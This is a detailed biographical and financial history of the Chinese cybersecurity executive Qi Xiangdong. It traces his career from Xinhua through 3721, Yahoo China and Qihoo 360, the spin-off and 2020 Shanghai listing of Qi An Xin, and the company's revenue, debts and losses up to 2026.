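# Qi Xiangdong: from Qihoo 360 president to Qi An Xin chairman

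## From Xinhua to the presidency of Qihoo 360, 1986–2015

Qi Xiangdong, born in October 1964, is a Chinese cybersecurity executive and the chairman of Qi An Xin, a Shanghai-listed company that sells security products and services to government bodies and businesses. He also sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body. In October 2026 he was also serving as Qi An Xin's board secretary, according to the reporter 齐 in *奇安信董秘离任 62岁的董事长齐向东还要代行职责 真辛苦！* (2026).

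### A radio engineer at Xinhua

Qi comes from Chifeng in Inner Mongolia. He studied radio communications at the Changchun College of Posts and Telecommunications, now part of Jilin University, and graduated in 1986. The best outline of his later career is the antivirus company Qihoo 360's *Form 20-F* for 2013, the annual report it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission while its shares traded in New York.

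In July 1986 Qi joined Xinhua, China's state news agency, and according to Qihoo 360's company filing he worked there until March 2004. A Chinese biography on the financial data site 10jqka says he rose from deputy division head to division head, assistant director and finally deputy director in the agency's communications technology bureau, but it doesn't date the promotions. The World Economic Forum's *Qi Xiangdong* page has a single entry for the whole period, which lists him as deputy director with the year 1986. Read literally, that would put a 21-year-old graduate near the top of a national bureau. The same page dates Qi's MBA, from the University of Science and Technology in Beijing, to 2005, while the filing gives 2007. The filing deserves more trust on both points because companies answer to US regulators for what they file, and conference biographies aren't held to that standard.

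### 3721 and Yahoo China

Qi left the agency through his connection with Zhou Hongyi, a programmer six years younger. Zhou had founded the company 3721 in 1998 so that Chinese people could use the web in their own language. Web addresses at the time consisted of Latin letters, an obstacle for anyone who read and wrote only Chinese. 3721's software let users open an organisation's site by typing its Chinese name into the address bar of Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser.

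The service earned its money from businesses, which paid to have their Chinese names lead to their websites. An affiliated company, Beijing 3721, sold them the keywords, according to IT World Canada. The South China Morning Post's *Yahoo! acquires HK software firm* compared the service to the Yellow Pages. 3721 claimed that 90% of Chinese internet browsers used it, according to *Yahoo's $120 Million Search Finds New Symbols* (Berniker, 2003).

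On 21 November 2003 Yahoo's Hong Kong subsidiary agreed to buy 3721 Network Software, the Hong Kong company that owned the technology. The press release attached to Yahoo's *Form 8-K* (2003) gives the price as up to about $120 million in cash, payable over two years and subject to conditions. The $120 million repeated in most later accounts was therefore the maximum, not necessarily the amount Yahoo finally paid.

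Yahoo said that 3721's address-bar searching would add to its own search service, and that 3721's handling of double-byte characters, which Chinese requires, let people enter search terms without English. It also said the deal would open a route to small and medium-sized businesses, the natural buyers of keywords. In China Daily's *Yahoo acquires leading 3721* (2003), David Lu, a Yahoo vice-president for North Asia, said more vaguely that the main attraction was 3721's "strong support to our businesses". Yahoo's regional head, Allan Kwan, mentioned 3721's people as well as its technology.

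Qihoo 360 dates Qi's appointment as general manager of 3721, responsible for overall operations and strategic planning, to August 2003, three months before Yahoo signed the deal to buy the company. Yahoo completed the purchase on 2 January 2004, according to its *Form 8-K/A* (2004), and Qi became a vice-president of Yahoo China that same month, according to Qihoo 360. The two companies' filings are consistent, but the Chinese biography on 10jqka omits 3721 and starts the Yahoo post in October 2003, before Yahoo had signed. An English biography on the same page gives January 2004, so the October date is probably a mistake or a merging of the two jobs.

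If Qi worked at Xinhua until March 2004, he spent about seven months on the staff of a state agency while managing a private internet company and then part of an American one. Qihoo 360 gave the dates but did not explain the overlap. Xinhua may have been slow to process his departure, or Qi may have kept a formal post so that he could return.

At Yahoo China Qi ran operations and marketing, and Zhou was chief executive. Both left in August 2005.

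### Qihoo 360 and the free antivirus business

Qihoo 360 says it was incorporated in the Cayman Islands on 9 June 2005, two months before Qi left Yahoo. It describes Qi as director and president since its "inception", which does not quite fit the Yahoo dates unless Qi held both jobs that summer. The August 2005 start date given on 10jqka is more plausible.

After leaving Yahoo, Zhou, the other founder, spent several months as a partner at the venture capital firm IDG before taking office. The Qihoo 360 filing lists him as chairman and chief executive from August 2006, while Yicai's *周鸿祎 Hongyi Zhou* (2011) gives March 2006, when he invested in the company. By either date, Qi had been president for at least half a year. Much of the early management, like the two founders, came from 3721 and Yahoo China. Cao Shu, a co-founder of 3721, became chief engineer in October 2005, and Shi Xiaohong,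 who had been chief technology officer at both companies, arrived in 2006.

The business that made the company large rested on giving security software away. Boao Forum's *ZHOU Hongyi周鸿祎* (2015) credits Zhou with introducing this model in 2006. For a while Qihoo 360 also resold other firms' antivirus programs, and in 2009 these sales brought in $16.3 million, half of its revenue. Then, in the last quarter of that year, the company released its own 360 Anti-Virus free of charge. Resale income fell by 76% in 2010, a drop that Marbridge Daily (2011), summarising the company's share prospectus, put down mainly to the free product. Income from internet services more than made up for it, as the accounts of Qihoo 360 show:

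| Year | Internet services ($m) | Resale of other firms' antivirus ($m) | Net income ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| 2010 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| 2011 | 167.0 | 0.9 | 15.6 |
| 2012 | 328.9 | 0.2 | 46.7 |
| 2013 | 671.1 | 0 | 99.7 |

Qihoo 360 made money from users of its free security software by leading them to its other products. Users who trusted 360 Safe Guard, the main program, often installed the company's browser too, which opened on the 360 Personal Start-up Page, a directory of links. Websites paid for a place on that page, which drew an average of 119 million visitors a day in late 2013. From 2012 the browser also sent searches to the company's own search engine, where advertisers paid for each click. These kinds of advertising made up 62% of revenue in 2013. Much of the rest came from games. Outside developers offered more than 800 games on the platform,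 and Qihoo 360 took a share of what players spent on in-game items.

Users also improved the product. When the software checked a file, it sent the file's digital fingerprint to Qihoo 360's servers, which compared it with a blacklist of malicious files and a whitelist of safe ones. A file that matched the blacklist was removed or quarantined, and one missing from the whitelist was analysed further. New malware found on one computer could therefore be blacklisted for all users at once. The lists grew faster as more computers reported, which gave the company a technical as well as a commercial reason to charge nothing.

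Qihoo 360's monthly users rose from 122 million in December 2008 to 231 million a year later. By January 2011 the company had 339 million, or 85.8% of Chinese internet users, as Qihoo 360 (2011) told investors when it priced its share offering. The figures come from the market research firm iResearch and are not fully independent, because Qihoo 360 had commissioned the report behind its claim to be China's third-largest internet company by users.

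Qihoo 360 began trading in New York on 30 March 2011. It sold 12.1 million American depositary shares, certificates representing shares in a foreign company, at $14.50 each, and the underwriters bought another 1.8 million under their option. The offering raised about $202 million before costs. The share price more than doubled on the first day, and FinanceAsia put the company's market value at almost $4 billion, or 82.5 times the profit forecast for 2012. Revenue kept doubling, and in 2014 it reached $1.39 billion, with net income of $222.8 million, according to Xinhua's *Qihoo 360 net income doubles in 2014* (2015).

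### President under Zhou

Zhou was chairman and chief executive of Qihoo 360, and Qi was a director and its president. The World Economic Forum profile describes Qi's role broadly, as responsibility for overall operation, market development, and forming and executing strategy. The company's results announcements suggest a narrower split. In the early 2011 announcement, Zhou discussed innovation and the plan to open the platform to outside developers, while Qi discussed execution, growth and margins. In the full-year announcement, Qi reported that online advertising had grown by 217% and that web games were still small but gaining ground. Investor-relations staff usually draft such remarks, so they are weak evidence of who decided what, but they are consistent with Qi's earlier jobs in operations at 3721 and then in operations and marketing at Yahoo China.

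Qi also owned a large share of the company. Yang and Wen (2011), in *Qihoo 360 Technology*, a broker's note from that November, put Qi's stake at 10.7% and that of Zhou, the chief executive, at 18.5%. By the end of 2013, according to the Qihoo 360 filing, Qi held 8.9% and Zhou 17.0%. The company had issued few new shares in between, so dilution explains only a small part of the fall in Qi's stake. The rest could be due to share sales or to employee awards from shares that Qi's holding company kept for that purpose.

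These percentages understate the influence of both men because Qihoo 360 had two classes of ordinary share. Each Class B share carried five votes and each Class A share carried one, and nearly all of Qi's holding was Class B. The share counts in the filing imply that Qi's 8.9% of the shares carried just under 20% of the votes, and Zhou's 17.0% about 38%. Together they had a majority, which Zhou did not have alone, so Qi's support was valuable in any contested vote.

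Zhou had the final say over share and option awards to employees. Qi's holding company, Young Vision, held the shares reserved for staff and their voting rights, but Zhou administered the pool and could set the restrictions on each grant. Under a separate option scheme, Zhou, as chief executive, also decided how many options each person received.

Qi was also one of the nominal owners of the Chinese companies through which Qihoo 360 operated. Chinese law restricted foreign ownership in telecommunications, so Qihoo 360, a Cayman company, controlled these companies by contract. The arrangement gave Qi little freedom of action, because the owners had pledged their shares to a Qihoo 360 subsidiary, which could also buy them out at the lowest price the law allowed. The economic benefit went to the listed company.

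Because of the New York listing, Qi had to leave the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts and the outside auditor, in February 2012. The exchange and the securities regulator required independent directors on the committee, and a serving president does not qualify. The company replaced him with Vivian Chen, an investor on the board. The announcement appears in Lehman, Lee & Xu's *China Corporate Governance in the News* (2012).

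### Consumer and enterprise security

Everything in the table above grew out of consumer security, meaning software that individuals used for free while Qihoo 360 sold their attention to advertisers. Enterprise security, which Qi An Xin sells, means products and services that organisations buy for their own protection. Global Venturing's *Qi An Xin files for $634m IPO* lists the company's customers as government agencies and firms in finance, energy and telecommunications, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange describes its range as "enterprise-class cybersecurity products and services".

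The free model does not carry over easily to ministries and banks. They have no use for a start-up page full of paid links, and they may not want fingerprints of their files going to an outside company's servers. Each has thousands of machines to manage from one place, older systems that it cannot switch off for an update, and a security department that wants somebody to call during an attack. A supplier has to win these customers one at a time, often adapt the product to each, and keep engineers on hand afterwards. Qihoo 360's income depended on how many people opened a browser, and an extra consumer cost it almost nothing. A supplier to ministries and banks depends on their contracts and budgets, and every new customer brings it more work.

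Qihoo 360's summary accounts for 2013 did not list enterprise security revenue separately. Qi became chairman of the group's new enterprise company in June 2014. According to the 10jqka biography, he remained president of Qihoo 360 until June 2016, a month before the $9.3 billion buyout led by Zhou (Burroughs, 2016, *China's Qihoo completes $9.3b take-private*).

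## The separation of the enterprise security business, 2014–2019

The Qihoo 360 group founded the company now called Qi An Xin on 16 June 2014 to run its enterprise security business. *Qihoo 360's Enterprise Arm Hits USD2.7 Billion Valuation on New Funding* (Zhang, 2018) dates the founding to May 2015, perhaps because the group began using the name 360 Enterprise Security Group around then. Qi An Xin's prospectus gives June 2014, according to *政企网络安全市场龙头奇安信冲刺科创板* (杨, 2020) in the China Securities Journal.

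### Netentsec and Legendsec

Qi An Xin grew partly by buying two older security companies, Netentsec (网康) and Legendsec (网神). *Qi An Xin*, an investment note by Yang and Platonov (2020), dates the Netentsec purchase to 2014 and the Legendsec purchase to 2016. The Netentsec date is wrong, unless it refers to an earlier, smaller deal. In a written reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, Qi An Xin (奇安信, 2020) said that it took control of Netentsec between August and December 2016 and bought the remaining shares in November 2017. It did this through a Hong Kong subsidiary that did not exist before February 2016. The 2016 date for Legendsec comes only from the investment note, so it deserves some caution.

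When it bought Netentsec, Qi An Xin did not make the filings that the law required for an overseas investment. Netentsec's parent was a Cayman Islands company, and Chinese exchange controls kept Qi An Xin from sending the money abroad, so it paid the sellers deposits in yuan inside China. In 2019 it moved the Hong Kong subsidiary under a new Shanghai company and completed the paperwork. Qi promised to cover any fine himself.

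Legendsec, which dates from 2006, now books most of the group's sales. Its 2019 revenue was 2.82 billion yuan, or 89% of the group's total. That is far more than an acquired firm's own products would be expected to bring in, so the group probably signs most of its contracts through Legendsec. The two companies also account for most of the group's goodwill (the amount paid for a business above the value of its net assets), which was 1.21 billion yuan at the end of 2019 according to Qi An Xin's draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书（申报稿）*.

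### Qi takes control, 2016

While Qi was building up the enterprise company, Zhou was taking its parent, Qihoo 360, off the New York exchange. Qihoo 360 agreed to a $9.3 billion buyout in December 2015, and its shares stopped trading in July 2016. Zhou then merged the business into a shell company in China while the government was tightening its policies on cybersecurity sovereignty, according to Song's *Chinese IT security firm 360 plans bold moves into enterprise-level security software*. The shares began trading in Shanghai in February 2018.

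Qi took majority ownership of the enterprise business in 2016. That July, he and a partnership he controlled agreed to put new capital into Qi An Xin, which registered the increase in September. After the increase, Qi held 55% of the company, 41.25% in his own name and 13.75% through the partnership. Qihoo 360 sold no shares at this stage, but the new capital diluted its stake to 33.75%, and it stopped counting Qi An Xin as a subsidiary in its accounts. The agreement valued the company at $389 million. Other contracts from the same year covered the transfer of assets and staff.

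In 2020 the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked whether Qi had really controlled Qi An Xin after this, because Qihoo 360 had kept several vetoes. Qi An Xin needed Qihoo 360's consent to change its share capital, distribute profits, merge, set up a staff share scheme or list on a stock exchange. The director nominated by Qihoo 360 also had to approve very large acquisitions, loans to outsiders above 10 million yuan, the chief executive's pay and transactions with related parties. Qi An Xin answered that these were ordinary investor protections. Qi chaired the board, nominated two of its three directors and later six of seven, and could propose the chief executive.

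The answer is convincing about running Qi An Xin, which Qi could do without Zhou's agreement. Zhou's veto over a listing was more serious, because Qi had repeatedly said he wanted to list the company separately from Qihoo 360, as Zhang reported in November 2018.

Later funding rounds diluted both holdings, as Qi An Xin's figures show:

| From | Qi, directly and through partnerships (%) | Qihoo 360 (%) |
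|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 55.0 | 33.8 |
| October 2017 | 49.7 | 27.4 |
| November 2017 | 48.1 | 26.5 |
| December 2017 | 45.8 | 25.3 |
| September 2018 | 42.8 | 23.6 |
| December 2018 | 41.0 | 22.6 |

### Two dates for the split

Sources date the separation of the two companies to either 2016 or 2019 because control changed hands almost three years before the other ties ended. Dou (2019), in *China SOE Invests Big in Qi An Xin as Cyber Security Firm*, and Caixin Global's *Losing Big Bucks?* (2020) both give 2016. Yang and Platonov date it to April 2019, as do Ye and Zhao (2019), in *Spat Grows Between Internet Security-Firm Bigwigs*. In 2016 Qi gained the majority and Qihoo 360 gave up control. In 2019 Qihoo 360 sold its shares, Zhou left Qi An Xin's board, and the two sides ended their agreements to share a brand and technology.

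Customers had little reason to notice the 2016 change, because the separation agreements required Qi An Xin to sell its main products under a brand containing "360". From 2017 it relabelled the Netentsec and Legendsec products to match. The company itself traded as 360 Enterprise Security Group. This may be why Ye and Zhao describe Qi as becoming chairman through the separation of April 2019, although he had already held the post for years.

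Qi left the Qihoo 360 presidency during the earlier stage of the separation. His Chinese biography dates his departure to June 2016, which is plausible because he agreed to invest in Qi An Xin a month later. The reply to the exchange shows only that he had left by the time Qihoo 360's shareholders approved the 2019 sale, when Zhou was the only director or senior manager of Qi An Xin who still held a post on the Qihoo 360 side.

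### The sale of April 2019

The board of Qihoo 360's listed company approved the sale of a subsidiary's entire 22.59% stake in Qi An Xin on 12 April 2019. Zhou abstained because he was also a director of Qi An Xin. Shareholders approved the sale on 29 April, and the subsidiary agreed the same day to sell the stake for 3.73 billion yuan.

News reports named China Electronics Corporation (CEC), a state-owned electronics group, as the buyer. However, the buyer in the contract was a partnership, Mingluo, which CEC's investment arm joined only on 7 May, replacing an individual investor. CEC and Qi An Xin announced their own partnership on 10 May. The April announcement had allowed for new partners on the buyer's side, so CEC may have been involved from the start, but the dates are not enough to confirm it.

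The price valued all of Qi An Xin at 16.48 billion yuan. Press coverage from November 2018 had put its value at 18.8 billion, and a further funding round before the sale, in December 2018, valued it at 20.65 billion. This must be the round that *Qi An Xin Group partner with China Electronics Corp* (Ouyang, 2019) describes as announced in January 2019, with 900 million yuan raised at a valuation of more than 20 billion. The figures are consistent, since 900 million is 4.4% of 20.65 billion and Qihoo 360's stake shrank by the same proportion that December.

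Qihoo 360 therefore sold its stake for about 20% less than a price investors had paid four months earlier. The stake would have been worth some 930 million yuan more at the December valuation. The exchange also asked about this discount and about possible side deals. Qi An Xin replied that the parties had followed a formal appraisal, which valued the stake at 3.72 billion yuan, whereas investors in a funding round pay for expected growth. Qi An Xin and the buyers denied any side arrangement.

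The appraisal shows how the parties arrived at the figure, but not why Qihoo 360 accepted it. Qihoo 360 may have done so because it wanted to sell a large block of shares quickly to a buyer acceptable to Qi An Xin's government customers, and because Qi An Xin was about to lose a well-known brand. New investors were less cautious and valued Qi An Xin at 23 billion yuan in September 2019.

Qi remained the largest shareholder. He held 27.7% in his own name, the figure Dou reports, and controlled 41.0% including the partnerships' shares, nearly twice the stake that CEC acquired.

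The deal gave Qi An Xin a state-owned shareholder, CEC, to help it approach state customers. Qi told Ouyang that the partnership would bring "strong support from the government" and help make Qi An Xin the world's leading brand. The two companies planned three security response centres, one each for enterprises under the central government, digital cities and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

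### The end of the shared brand and technology

Zhou, Qi and their companies signed a termination agreement on the day of the sale. Under the agreement, products that customers had already bought could keep the Qihoo 360 brand and technology permanently. Qi An Xin had 36 months, until April 2022, to replace both in products already on sale or in development.

Most of the technical work concerned Tianqing (天擎), a program organisations use to manage and protect all their computers. The old version relied on Qihoo 360 for its virus-scanning engines, the drivers that blocked suspicious behaviour, and the servers that looked up unknown files. The engines and servers only worked together, so Qi An Xin could not replace just one of them. In July 2019 it released a version with its own engines, drivers and servers. It kept paying Qihoo 360 to maintain the old engines for existing customers and planned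 to stop selling the old version in volume at the end of 2020. Tianqing brought in 422 million yuan in 2019, 13% of Qi An Xin's revenue.

The name change also led the main distributor to return unsold stock, because the boxes and the machines inside carried the old logo. Products with a "360" label still made up 21% of revenue in the first quarter of 2020. According to 杨, the company warned in its prospectus that the new name might temporarily reduce recognition and raise selling costs, but it expected a separate brand to suit a specialist supplier better in the long run.

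Qi An Xin told the exchange that the change had not hurt it, citing 74% revenue growth in 2019. This growth is weak evidence because the company could still sell the old products under the old name for most of that year. Its sales after April 2022 are a better test.

### Independence or a rift

Song reports an internal email in which Zhou wrote that, without the sale, Qi An Xin would lack the independence it needed to list in China. Zhou also called the investment very successful because it would return nearly 4 billion yuan. He wrote that Qihoo 360 had supplied its brand, technology and data, and in this way "could grow a public company from nothing". If the $389 million valuation of 2016 included Qi's new capital, Qihoo 360's one-third stake was worth about $131 million then, and it sold for roughly four times as much.

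The prospectus gives a second reason besides independence. 杨 reports that Qihoo 360 was planning to enter the enterprise market and would have become a competitor while holding more than a fifth of Qi An Xin. It is reasonable for an exchange to worry that a shareholder could use a veto over mergers and share issues against a rival.

Caixin Global gives a more personal account, in which Qi An Xin drifted away from its parent during a rift between the founders, and Qi took it over in 2016 as part of the settlement. The article doesn't explain the rift or name a source for the settlement. The 2016 agreement shows some wariness. It banned poaching, for example, and counted it as a serious breach if Qi An Xin gave shares to Qihoo 360's managers or staff without permission. But companies that divide a workforce often agree to such bans, even when they part amicably.

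The two accounts mostly concern different years. A listing explains why Qihoo 360 had to give up its remaining stake in 2019, when Shanghai was about to open the STAR Market, its new board for technology companies, but not why one founder took over the enterprise business in 2016 while the other kept everything else. The 2016 split could have been the result of a falling-out or an ordinary division between two businesses with different customers, and only Caixin's reporting favours a falling-out.

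### Qihoo 360 returns to enterprise security

In the same email, Zhou announced that Qihoo 360 would enter the enterprise security market itself, even as it was leaving that market as a shareholder. He proposed to invest in 50 or even more than 100 security start-ups and hoped to take ten of them public.

The disagreement became public in August 2019, around an industry event in Beijing that both men were attending. Shortly before the event, Zhou made remarks that Ye and Zhao do not quote but read as implied criticism of Qi An Xin's branding, staffing policy and data quality. Qi responded in his first public comments on the separation. He said that few customers had raised concerns about the separation, and that Qihoo 360's data was of little value to them because it came mostly from individual users, while Qi An Xin's customers were mainly companies and government bodies. Asked whether the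 companies now competed directly, he said that he "doesn't think the two companies are rivals". The event was still running when the article appeared, and the two men had not met there by then.

Qi's point about data is partly right, since an attack aimed at one ministry may never appear on home computers. But much malware attacks both government and home computers, and when Qi spoke, his company was still paying Qihoo 360 to run virus engines and file look-ups for its own customers. His denial of any rivalry is less convincing. Less than a year later, his company's prospectus cited Qihoo 360's planned entry into the market as a reason for the sale, and Qi An Xin told the exchange that new entrants, including Qihoo 360, could intensify competition.

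Qihoo 360 did follow through. On 31 August 2020 it added government customers to the name of its enterprise unit, according to 环球网's *破局数字时代大安全,360企业安全更名“政企安全”*, which reads much like a company announcement. By then the unit was building or running security infrastructure for Chongqing, Tianjin, Qingdao and other places, the same kind of public customer that Qi An Xin served. The article also says Qihoo 360 took back all the brand, technology and data rights in April 2019, which overlooks the transition period. In 2022 the unit became 360 Digital Security Group.

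### The US Entity List

In May 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it would add 24 organisations, including two Qihoo 360 companies, to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send listed organisations goods or technology covered by US export rules. The department said the 24 posed a significant risk of supporting purchases for military use in China, but gave no separate reasons for including Qihoo 360. Qi An Xin was not among the 24. It had applied to list its shares in Shanghai earlier that month, a little over a year after Qihoo 360 sold its last shares in the company.

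## The 2020 STAR Market listing and the company since

Qi An Xin was still losing money when it applied to list. Its revenue rose from 1.82 billion yuan in 2018 to 3.15 billion in 2019, but it had net losses of 952 million and 552 million yuan in those years, according to Deal Street Asia's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm Seeks to Raise $634 Million in STAR Market IPO* (2020). The main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen required a record of profits, so the company could not have listed there.

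The STAR Market opened in July 2019 with looser listing rules. A company can qualify on its expected market value combined with another measure, such as revenue or research spending. One route requires an expected market value of at least 3 billion yuan and revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the latest year, and Qi An Xin had more than ten times the required revenue. The exchange questions each applicant in writing and the securities regulator then registers the offering, but investors must judge for themselves what a loss-making business is worth.

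### From the last private round to the first day of trading

In September 2019 investors including IDG Capital put 1.5 billion yuan into Qi An Xin at a valuation of 23 billion. The company filed its prospectus on 11 May 2020, hoping to raise 4.5 billion yuan for work on cloud and big-data security, connected devices and "zero trust" systems, which check every user and device instead of trusting those already inside a network. The regulator registered the offering on 6 July, and trading began on 22 July.

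Qi An Xin sold 101,941,579 new shares at 56.10 yuan each. This raised 5.72 billion yuan, or 5.41 billion after costs, according to the 2023 supervision report by 中信建投证券, the securities firm that sponsored the listing. The new shares made up 15% of the 679.6 million shares outstanding after the offering. Some press reports wrongly give that total as the number sold. At the offer price, the company was worth 38.1 billion yuan. Excluding the new money, it was worth 32.4 billion, about 41% more than in the private round ten months earlier.

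Qi An Xin's share price more than doubled on the first day. Caixin Global reported that it fell 2% to 131 yuan on the second day, so the first close must have been near 134 yuan. That valued the company at about 90 billion yuan, or 29 times its 2019 revenue. The stake that Qihoo 360 had sold for 3.73 billion yuan fifteen months earlier would have been worth about 16 billion yuan, even after dilution.

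That first price was a poor guide to the company's value. Only 69.2 million shares, about a tenth of the total, could be traded at first, and the STAR Market set no limit on first-day gains, which the older boards usually capped at 44%. Investors were also keen on loss-making technology companies. Shares in the chipmaker Cambricon had more than tripled on their first day, 20 July.

### How Qi controls the company

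At Qihoo 360 most of Qi's shares carried five votes each. Qi An Xin has no special voting shares, so his control depends on the number of ordinary shares behind him. Two partnerships, Anyuan Chuangzhi (安源创志) and Qi'an No. 3 (奇安叁号), act in concert with him, which means that their votes count together with his. The holdings in March 2024 follow from two of the sponsor's documents, the 2023 report and a check that 中信建投证券 made before some of the partnerships' shares became tradable:

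| Holder | Shares (millions) | Stake in Qi An Xin (%) | Qi's own interest (millions of shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi Xiangdong, directly | 149.6 | 21.8 | 149.6 |
| Anyuan Chuangzhi | 49.7 | 7.3 | 25.5 |
| Qi'an No. 3 | 22.2 | 3.2 | 0.05 |
| Total | 221.5 | 32.3 | 175.1 |

Qi therefore controlled 32.3% of the votes but owned only 25.6% of the company. The difference belonged to other investors in the partnerships, who owned almost all of Qi'an No. 3.

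The other shareholders could outvote Qi, who holds 32.3% of the shares, but only if enough of them voted and agreed. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for mergers, capital increases and changes to the company's articles, so he can block these decisions alone whenever holders of less than 97% of the shares vote.

CEC, the state-owned group that had bought into the company in 2019, held much less than Qi. The 2019 sale and later share issues imply that it held about 21% before the listing and 18% after it. Deal Street Asia reported CEC's stake before the listing as 38.3%, but that was Qi's stake, of which he held 25.9% directly and about 12.5% through the partnerships.

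Qi's percentage may have fallen since 22 March 2024, when 46.4 million of the partnerships' shares, equal to 6.8% of the company, became tradable. These shares belonged to the other investors. Qi kept his own 175.1 million locked up and promised not to sell any for another six months. If the partnerships have sold all their tradable shares, his percentage would be down to 25.6%. They had some reason to wait, because they had promised not to sell below the offer price for two years after the lock-up.

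### Growth to 2023, then a fall of a third

Revenue reached 4.16 billion yuan in 2020 and kept growing for three more years. In 2024 it fell by almost a third.

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit or loss (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.22 | 0.06 |
| 2023 | 6.44 | 0.07 |
| 2024 | 4.35 | −1.38 |
| 2025 | 4.39 | −1.29 |
| First half of 2026 | 1.50 | −0.41 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 0.77 | −0.76 |

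The small profits of 2022 and 2023 depended on one-off items, which usually include investment gains and some government grants. Without them, Qi An Xin lost 306 million yuan in 2022 and 97 million in 2023, and its sponsor still listed "not yet profitable" among the company's risks. Press reports often mix up results with and without one-off items. For 2019, Caixin Global gives a loss of 690 million yuan, which probably excludes one-off gains, while Deal Street Asia gives 552 million.

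In June 2023 the Shanghai exchange formally warned Qi An Xin, Qi as its chairman, and its finance chief, Liu Hongjin, because the company's preliminary results were inaccurate and it had not published the correction the rules required.

The loss of the "360" brand probably did not cause the fall in revenue, which came almost two years after the transition period ended in April 2022. Revenue in 2022 was nearly double that of 2019, and it grew again in 2023. By then the company had also made its own name better known as the official cybersecurity sponsor of the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing.

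Qi An Xin blamed the later losses on customers' tighter budgets, price competition and the cost of research. The company spent 1.49 billion yuan on research in 2023, or 23% of revenue, and more than a third of its roughly 9,350 employees worked in it. But it had spent more on research in 2022, when it reported a profit.

Lost sales explain the change much better. In 2023 the company kept about 65 fen of each yuan of revenue after paying the direct costs of its products and services. At that rate, the 2.09 billion yuan fall in revenue in 2024 would have cut profit by about 1.37 billion yuan. Profit actually fell by 1.45 billion. Most of the other costs were salaries, which don't fall when government customers postpone orders.

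The reasons sales fell so far are less clear. Tight budgets are a plausible one, since most customers were public bodies and large, often state-owned, companies. But if these customers had only delayed their orders, revenue should have recovered in 2025, and it grew by just 1%. The company may also have chosen to give up some sales. By 2024 its first priority was collecting money and improving cash flow, and insisting on timely payment may have meant turning down some contracts.

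### The exchange's questions about unpaid bills

In 2024 the Shanghai exchange sent Qi An Xin questions about its accounts for 2023, the year before revenue fell. Customers owed the company 7.38 billion yuan at the end of 2023, 30% more than a year earlier and more than a full year's revenue. About 5.30 billion of this, or 71.8%, was overdue, according to CSC Financial's (中信建投证券) opinion on the company's reply. By the time of the reply, after the end of May 2024, Qi An Xin had collected 15.9% of the 7.38 billion.

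The company answered that the final customers for its products were government departments, police forces, courts, the military and large firms, whose payments depend on public budgets and long approvals. Many of its contracts were small parts of larger projects, and the final customer often paid nobody until it had accepted the whole project. Payment had slowed further in 2023 because of the economy and the state of public finances. Qi An Xin said it had not relaxed its credit terms and considered the risk of non-payment low.

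One of the debts came from a 390 million yuan contract that Qi An Xin signed in 2017 with a state-owned company in Yanping, a district of Nanping in Fujian province. The contract covered a city security centre, protected public wireless networks and other systems. Qi An Xin had received 312 million yuan. The remaining 78 million was still unpaid more than five years after it entered the accounts, and Qi An Xin had written off all of it.

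Late payment also reduces profit, even if the customer eventually pays. Qi An Xin's accounting policy is to set aside 5% of a bill in the first year, 15% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, up to 100% after five years. At the end of 2023 it had 2.10 billion yuan of bills between one and two years old. If they all stayed unpaid for another year, the company would set aside a further 315 million yuan. In 2023 its provisions for bad debts grew by 434 million yuan, about six times its net profit.

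Its competitors had a similar problem, though for most it was less severe. Bills more than a year old made up 47% of the unpaid total at Qi An Xin, compared with an average of 31% at six other Chinese security companies. Qi An Xin pointed out that the share was 46% at Venustech (启明星辰), the competitor most like it in products and customers. This supports its claim that the customers were the cause, but it doesn't make the money any safer, because both companies could be waiting for the same local governments to pay.

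The exchange also asked why Qi An Xin had borrowed so much while holding plenty of cash. Its short-term loans had risen from 247 million to 1.76 billion yuan in a year, and it had 2.06 billion in cash. The company replied that public customers plan their purchases in the first half of the year and accept and pay for most of the work in the last quarter, while it pays salaries every month. In 2023 its operations used 1.83 billion yuan in the first nine months and brought in 1.05 billion in the last three. This pattern explains why it needed loans during the year, but its operations still used 778 million yuan more than they brought in over the full year, after shortfalls of 1.30 billion in 2021 and 1.26 billion in 2022. By the end of 2023 it had also spent all the money from the listing.

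Qi An Xin's answer to a question about its largest customers showed how weak its growth already was in 2023. CEC bought 396 million yuan of products that year and became its second-largest customer. Qi An Xin said the two were working together on a major national project and that CEC had paid in full. CEC was not among the top five customers in 2022, so it spent at most 64 million yuan that year, the amount the fifth-largest customer spent. Its purchases therefore rose by at least 332 million yuan in 2023, while Qi An Xin's total revenue grew by 220 million, which means combined sales to all other customers fell.

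### The losses of 2026

Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 2.27 billion yuan, 20% less than a year earlier, and the net loss was 1.17 billion. 第一财经's *奇安信：前三季度净利润亏损11.69亿元* (2026) puts the third-quarter loss at 757 million yuan, almost as much as the quarter's revenue. The first-half figures in the table are the nine-month figures minus the third-quarter figures.

Qi An Xin attributed the change in its results mainly to smaller gains in the value of its long-term investments. That may explain the third quarter's swing from profit to loss, but not the 30% fall in revenue in the same quarter. Nine-month figures usually look worse than the full year because much of the revenue arrives in the fourth quarter. Fourth-quarter revenue was about 1.55 billion yuan in 2025, and the same amount in 2026 would still leave annual revenue near 3.8 billion, the lowest since 2019.

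The company emphasized AI and exports. Orders for its AI products more than tripled to over 50 million yuan, and overseas revenue rose by 139%, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI订单量大增223%、出海暴涨139%！奇安信2026年前三季营收22.66亿元* (2026). The AI orders were about 2% of nine-month revenue, far too little to replace the lost sales. Cost cuts have helped more so far. Selling, administrative and other overheads fell by 155 million yuan. The cash shortfall from operations shrank by 127 million, but it was still about 920 million, judging by the percentages given.

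Investors had marked the company down long before it published these results on 30 October 2026. Its market value that day was 16.6 billion yuan, according to 雷 (2026), in *奇安信第三季营收7.7亿，同比降30% 净亏7.6亿 市值166亿*. That is less than half its value at the offer price and under a fifth of its value after the first day of trading. It is also almost exactly the 16.48 billion yuan valuation at which Qihoo 360 sold its entire stake in 2019, even though Qi An Xin has since raised almost 7 billion yuan from investors.

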